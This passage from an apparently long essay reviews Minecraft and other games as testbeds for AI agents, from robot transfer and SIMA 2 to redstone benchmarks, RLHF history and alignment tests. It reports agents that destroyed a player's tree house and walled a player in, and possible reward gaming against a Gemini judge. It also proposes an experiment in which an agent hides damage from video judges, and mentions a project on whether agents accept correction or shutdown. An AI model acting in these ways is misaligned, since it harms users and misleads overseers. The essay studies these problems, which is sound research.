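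Zhou, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Enhanced Embodied Learning with Event and Foresight Pretraining*, trained a model designed for robots on part of the same collection. Its success rate on LIBERO rose from 85.9% to 90.6% across 2,000 attempts. Results improved on 24 of the 40 tasks and got worse on ten. Successes at putting two mugs on their plates rose from 14 to 30 out of 50 attempts, while successes at putting soup and tomato sauce in a basket fell from 42 to 24. Zhou and colleagues point out that the model with game training had also trained for longer, which may explain some of the gain. The same is true of Choi and colleagues' model.

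*From Gameplay to Policy* (2026) has a better control. The team trained a network on recordings of people playing a game with their bare hands, then used its predictions to guide a real humanoid robot. The robot succeeded in 41 of 60 attempts, compared with 30 without the network and 28 with the network but no game training, so the game data seems to have helped. But the players' hand movements are much closer to what the robot has to do than key presses in Minecraft are.

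### SIMA 2: carrying skills into Minecraft

In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) trained one agent on three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim. The agent is a small Gemini model that sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. The team left Minecraft out of the agent's game training, then tested the agent on 50 MineDojo tasks that a program could check.

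SIMA 2 completed 26 of the 50 types of task at least some of the time, while its predecessor completed two. People who had played other video games but never Minecraft succeeded in about 19% of their first attempts at 16 of the tasks. But they learned the game within two or three tasks, so the comparison with SIMA 2 only applies to complete beginners.

General knowledge alone wasn't enough to do well in the games used for training, where the small Gemini model succeeded in 3.2% of tasks before it had learned from gameplay, and a larger one in 7.0%. The training also lowered scores on other tests. SIMA 2 scored 15% lower than the original model in mathematics and 20% lower in science, in relative terms. The SIMA Team call these reductions modest, but the drop in science seems larger than that.

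This is good evidence that an agent can use skills from some games in another game. The SIMA Team also put SIMA 2 into photorealistic worlds generated by another AI system, Genie 3, where it could often walk to a place it was told to find. They present this as a step towards robots but report no tests on a robot. In the generated worlds, the agent still acts through keypresses, and its mistakes can't injure anyone.

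### Learned rewards and saved programs

MineCLIP rewarded agents for matching a written description. The SIMA Team applied the same general idea with a much stronger model, using Gemini to score video of each attempt from 0 to 100 for completing the task without unnecessary actions. They adjusted Gemini's instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos.

When SIMA 2 first played ASKA, a Viking survival game it hadn't trained on, it reached the passing score of 50 on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training on its own scored attempts, it passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced players. But Gemini supplied both the reward and the final marks, so the agent may partly have learned what Gemini scores highly rather than how to do the tasks better. A second experiment provides better evidence.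 People told the trained agent what to do next in ASKA's technology tree, and it got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

Both experiments took place in games, so they don't show that such rewards would be safe for training a robot. Robots still need them, though, because a real kitchen has no internal game state to check.

The evidence for libraries of reusable programs is weaker. Voyager's library helped it in a new Minecraft world, but later MC-EvoBench tests showed no benefit from related experience. Both studies tested agents only in Minecraft. Programmers were saving useful code long before Voyager, so an office agent that does the same isn't much evidence that the lesson came from Minecraft.

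### Blocks are easier to handle than objects

A Minecraft character picks up most items by walking over them, and a block stays where the player puts it, whereas a robot has to grip a cup without dropping or breaking it. In Choi and colleagues' work, YouTube footage helped with navigation but made the model worse at handling objects on LIBERO. They attribute this decline to the need for precise human examples.

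An agent doesn't have to learn everything from the game. Both studies of recorded play later used robot demonstrations to teach the model how a real or simulated arm moves. Games can also be useful because they leave out physical difficulties. A researcher can test whether an agent can plan an experiment without waiting for a robot that can hold a test tube. For agents that only use software, the missing physical difficulties hardly matter.

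### Nothing stays broken

The four agents that killed the Ender Dragon died 605 times on the way, and the run still counts as a success. A delivery robot that fell down the stairs that often would be considered a failure even if it completed its delivery, and an agent that sends a confidential file to the wrong person can't undo the mistake by restarting from a saved world.

Researchers can reduce agents' need to make mistakes during training. Dreamer 4 learned from recordings alone how to find diamonds, although it rarely succeeded. Researchers can also deny agents a second chance, for example by using Minecraft's Hardcore mode, in which death is permanent.

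But permanent death would mainly teach an agent to protect itself. An agent loses its items when it falls into lava, but the game does nothing when it flattens a villager's house. An experiment about lasting harm would need its own record of damage to other people's property, and would have to forbid the agent from resetting the world to undo that damage.

### Does success show more than recall?

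Players have described Minecraft's rules in many videos, wiki pages and forum posts, and language models have learned from much of this material. A model that makes an iron pickaxe may just be reproducing a recipe from its training data. Memorized recipes would be useful in Minecraft but not in a workplace where nobody has written down how things work.

Ju and colleagues tried to remove this advantage in their MineExplorer benchmark. They had Claude Opus 4.6 compare 3,382 basic tasks with a summary of Minecraft's rules and reject those that depended on knowledge specific to the game, which left 1,497. They combined these into tasks with one to four steps, but didn't tell the agent all the steps. For example, an agent told to mine a block might have to work out that it needs a tool first.

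These are the success rates of the two best models. The last column shows what Claude would score if every extra step were as easy as a one-step task and had no effect on the others:

| Steps | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude, if steps were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.7% | 74.2% | 77.7% |
| 2 | 32.7% | 28.7% | 60.4% |
| 3 | 20.7% | 15.2% | 46.9% |
| 4 | 12.3% | 8.4% | 36.4% |

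The one-step results partly answer the objection about recall, since the models did well without relying on odd recipes. But as tasks needed more steps, success fell much faster than accumulating mistakes alone would explain. Working out the missing steps and navigating both seem to be part of the difficulty. Navigation was the most common problem people found when they examined Claude's failures. The three-minute limit also leaves less time for each step of a longer task.

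Claude helped choose and build the tasks, and people checked them by watching Claude attempt them, so the benchmark may suit Claude slightly better than other models. Such an advantage wouldn't explain why Gemini's scores fell in the same way.

*Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test of unfamiliar knowledge. Its benchmark, SciCrafter, uses redstone, a Minecraft material that carries signals much like a wire. The agent must build a circuit in which one button lights a number of lamps, either together or in a given sequence.

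A signal in redstone dust loses one unit of strength per block and disappears after 15. A repeater restores it, but works in only one direction and adds a short delay. An agent can often light four lamps at once with simple wiring. With 64, it needs repeaters and has to balance their delays so that the lamps still come on together. In one failed circuit for 32 lamps, the repeaters faced backwards and cut off 24 of the lamps.

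Each model worked through 25 tasks eight times, with up to 50 button presses per task. The team then repeated the test with two kinds of help. The first was a hint about what to investigate, such as the direction of signals, but not the answer. The second was a "scientist" agent that ran controlled experiments and wrote the findings in a shared notebook.

| Model | No help | Hints | Hints and scientist |
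|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.0% | 52.5% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 51.0% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.0% | 46.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 10.5% | 37.5% | 46.5% |

The hints at least doubled the success rate of each of the four models. The agents could often find out how redstone worked once they knew what to ask, but many hadn't noticed the gaps in their knowledge. Zhou and colleagues caution that a hint may also remind an agent to experiment. Even with both kinds of help, no model solved the hardest level.

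The notebook's format also seemed to matter. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 64.0% of attempts when each entry gave a claim, its evidence, its limits and an example, compared with 58.0% with free-form notes. The difference is only 12 successes in 200, so it may be due to chance.

Redstone isn't truly unfamiliar, because players have documented it in detail, and the scientist agent had a basic Minecraft wiki. The low scores show that recall wasn't enough, but a high score wouldn't prove that an agent had discovered anything. To test for discovery, researchers would have to change the rules, perhaps by making signals fade after nine blocks, and the team plans to add such changes. The models tested in both benchmarks are also older than the best of late 2026, which may do considerably better.

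When SciCrafter's agents misunderstood how a repeater worked, the lamps stayed dark, so they could see that something was wrong. An agent building a village house can misunderstand what its owner wants and finish the house without seeing any sign of the mistake.

### Fan's warning about Minecraft tricks

Jim Fan, the NVIDIA researcher who led MineDojo, said on the AI company Imbue's podcast that researchers should "resist the urge to overfit, to cheat". He worried that they would find methods specific to Minecraft that solved MineDojo's tasks but worked nowhere else.

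Some gains in Minecraft come from task-specific engineering that may not carry over to real-world deployment. In the 2021 diamond competition, the best score on the track that let teams write their own rules was more than eight times the best score on the restricted track. GoUp's house-building scripts are impressive engineering, but someone who wanted a robot to build a shed would have to start again. Even MineCLIP needed different reward formulas for animals and for objects that stay still.

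A method can apply to many games even when an agent built with it works in only one. OpenAI's network for inferring actions worked only in Minecraft, but Choi and colleagues trained one on several games. It identified 61% of keypresses correctly in Minecraft, compared with 54% for a network trained on Minecraft alone. In Battlefield 6, a shooter it hadn't seen, it got 48% right, compared with 62% for a network trained on that game. Testing on unfamiliar games exposes this kind of weakness, so SIMA 2's results in Minecraft are more informative than another high score from an agent designed for Minecraft.

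### Perfect information

Many language-model agents get an exact text description of the game. In LiveCraft, this kind of description and simple commands together greatly raised Claude's score. A robot has no equivalent list of everything in the room.

Software agents can often read exact data, such as the contents of a database, and making them work from a picture of it would make the test less realistic. But *Watch and Learn* uses only screenshots because the text descriptions behind real applications are often incomplete, inconsistent or missing. An agent tested with perfect text in Minecraft may therefore struggle with office software as well as in a kitchen. Researchers should test agents with the kind of information they will have in real use, including its errors.

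### What a short video leaves out

A BASALT judge can watch an entire attempt at building a house in 12 minutes and see the village, the finished building and usually any damage. Judges still often disagree, and the SIMA Team collected five ratings per video because of such disagreement.

Outside the game, an agent's work may look fine on video but cause harm that the video doesn't show. A repair to an accounting program might pass every test today and produce wrong tax returns next April. People may also disagree about whether something is harmful. A building that pleases its owner can block a neighbour's light, and showing the video to more strangers won't settle whose wishes should count.

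Minecraft could help researchers study the hidden and delayed cases, because the game can log every block that changes. They could have an agent build a good-looking house while quietly draining the village's farm, show judges the video, and compare their verdicts with the log. They could then test whether extra camera angles or a later visit helped the judges notice the damage. The log wouldn't help them decide how to weigh the owner's view against the neighbour's, but the game allows several people with different wishes to share a village.

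### Did chatbots learn from Minecraft?

Learning from human feedback is most widely used in language models, and little of the method came from Minecraft. The 2017 experiments with human preferences used Atari games and simulated robots. Researchers then applied the approach to text, and OpenAI released InstructGPT, a model trained this way to follow instructions, in January 2022, before VPT, MineDojo and the second BASALT contest.

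InstructGPT first learned to copy answers that people had written. Researchers then trained a reward model on people's rankings of its answers, using the same formula that NotYourRL tried for BASALT. Finally, reinforcement learning penalized the model for drifting too far from its earlier behavior. OpenAI's Minecraft agent was trained with a similar penalty, but language-model researchers were already using one by then.

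The same methods worked much better for text. One likely reason is that a language model can already write a passable answer before anyone gives it feedback, so people can choose between good and bad answers. The BASALT agents that learned from preferences rarely built anything resembling a house, and if neither video contains a house, choosing one teaches the agent little about houses. Comparing Minecraft videos is also slow, whereas someone can read two short answers in a minute.

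Preferences can only reinforce behaviour that an agent sometimes produces, and this probably applies to deployed systems too. A company that wants human feedback to improve a robot's cleaning first needs a robot that sometimes cleans. The Minecraft results illustrate this vividly but don't prove it, because the unsuccessful teams also had little time and few comparisons.

Feedback on text has the same weakness as feedback on videos, since a persuasive answer can be wrong.

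### Would a well-behaved chatbot behave well in Minecraft?

Yonatan Cale has proposed using Minecraft to test whether training a model to do what people want carries over to a new setting. Cale was struck by examples of language models playing alongside people. When one player asked for wood, the model chopped down the player's tree house. When another asked for protection, the model started walling the player in.

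A Minecraft agent could become excellent at collecting wood while becoming a worse companion, whereas a chess agent that plays better is usually doing more of what its user wants. Cale suggests taking a model that learned good behaviour from feedback on other subjects and training it to play Minecraft using only measurable goals, such as filling a chest with gold. People would then play with it and see whether the game was still fun. Nobody would give it feedback on tree houses or beautiful waterfalls beforehand, because the test is whether it can work out such things for itself.

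One of several objections to the proposal was that an agent needs some way of learning what people want in Minecraft, and that models weren't yet capable enough to manage without training on the game. This is less of a problem now that general-purpose models can play for hours through Mineflayer. But the objection also raises the harder question of how to distinguish skill from good behaviour, since a model that doesn't recognise a tree house as somebody's property could be lacking either.

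The interface may also be a cause. Some agents have a command that lets them collect the nearest wood without looking at it. If an agent cuts down a tree house it never saw, that shows little about its values, so a fair test would have to make sure the agent knew what it was cutting down.

Cale acknowledges that Minecraft isn't really new to language models, which have probably read about considerate and inconsiderate players, so good behaviour might again be recall. One reply was that bad behaviour would still be informative, because a model that fails in a familiar game would probably do worse in a stranger setting. This seems right, but another reply raised a complication: models know that Minecraft is a game, and friends sometimes play pranks on each other in games. Cale's answer is to present the model as an assistant, which shouldn't play pranks.

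Others suggested simpler tests, such as whether an agent stays inside a set area. Cale objected that a few lines of code could enforce such a boundary, so passing would be weak evidence that the agent understood what people wanted.

Nobody seems to have published the full experiment. EleutherAI's *Alignment MineTest* describes a related project on whether agents let people correct them or shut them down. It uses Minetest, an open-source game engine similar to Minecraft, but the group was still building the basic tools when it wrote the description. Microsoft's MineNPC-Task put language-model agents alongside real players in 2026. It recorded only whether the agents completed the players' requests, so an agent that was asked for wood and took it from a tree house would count as successful.
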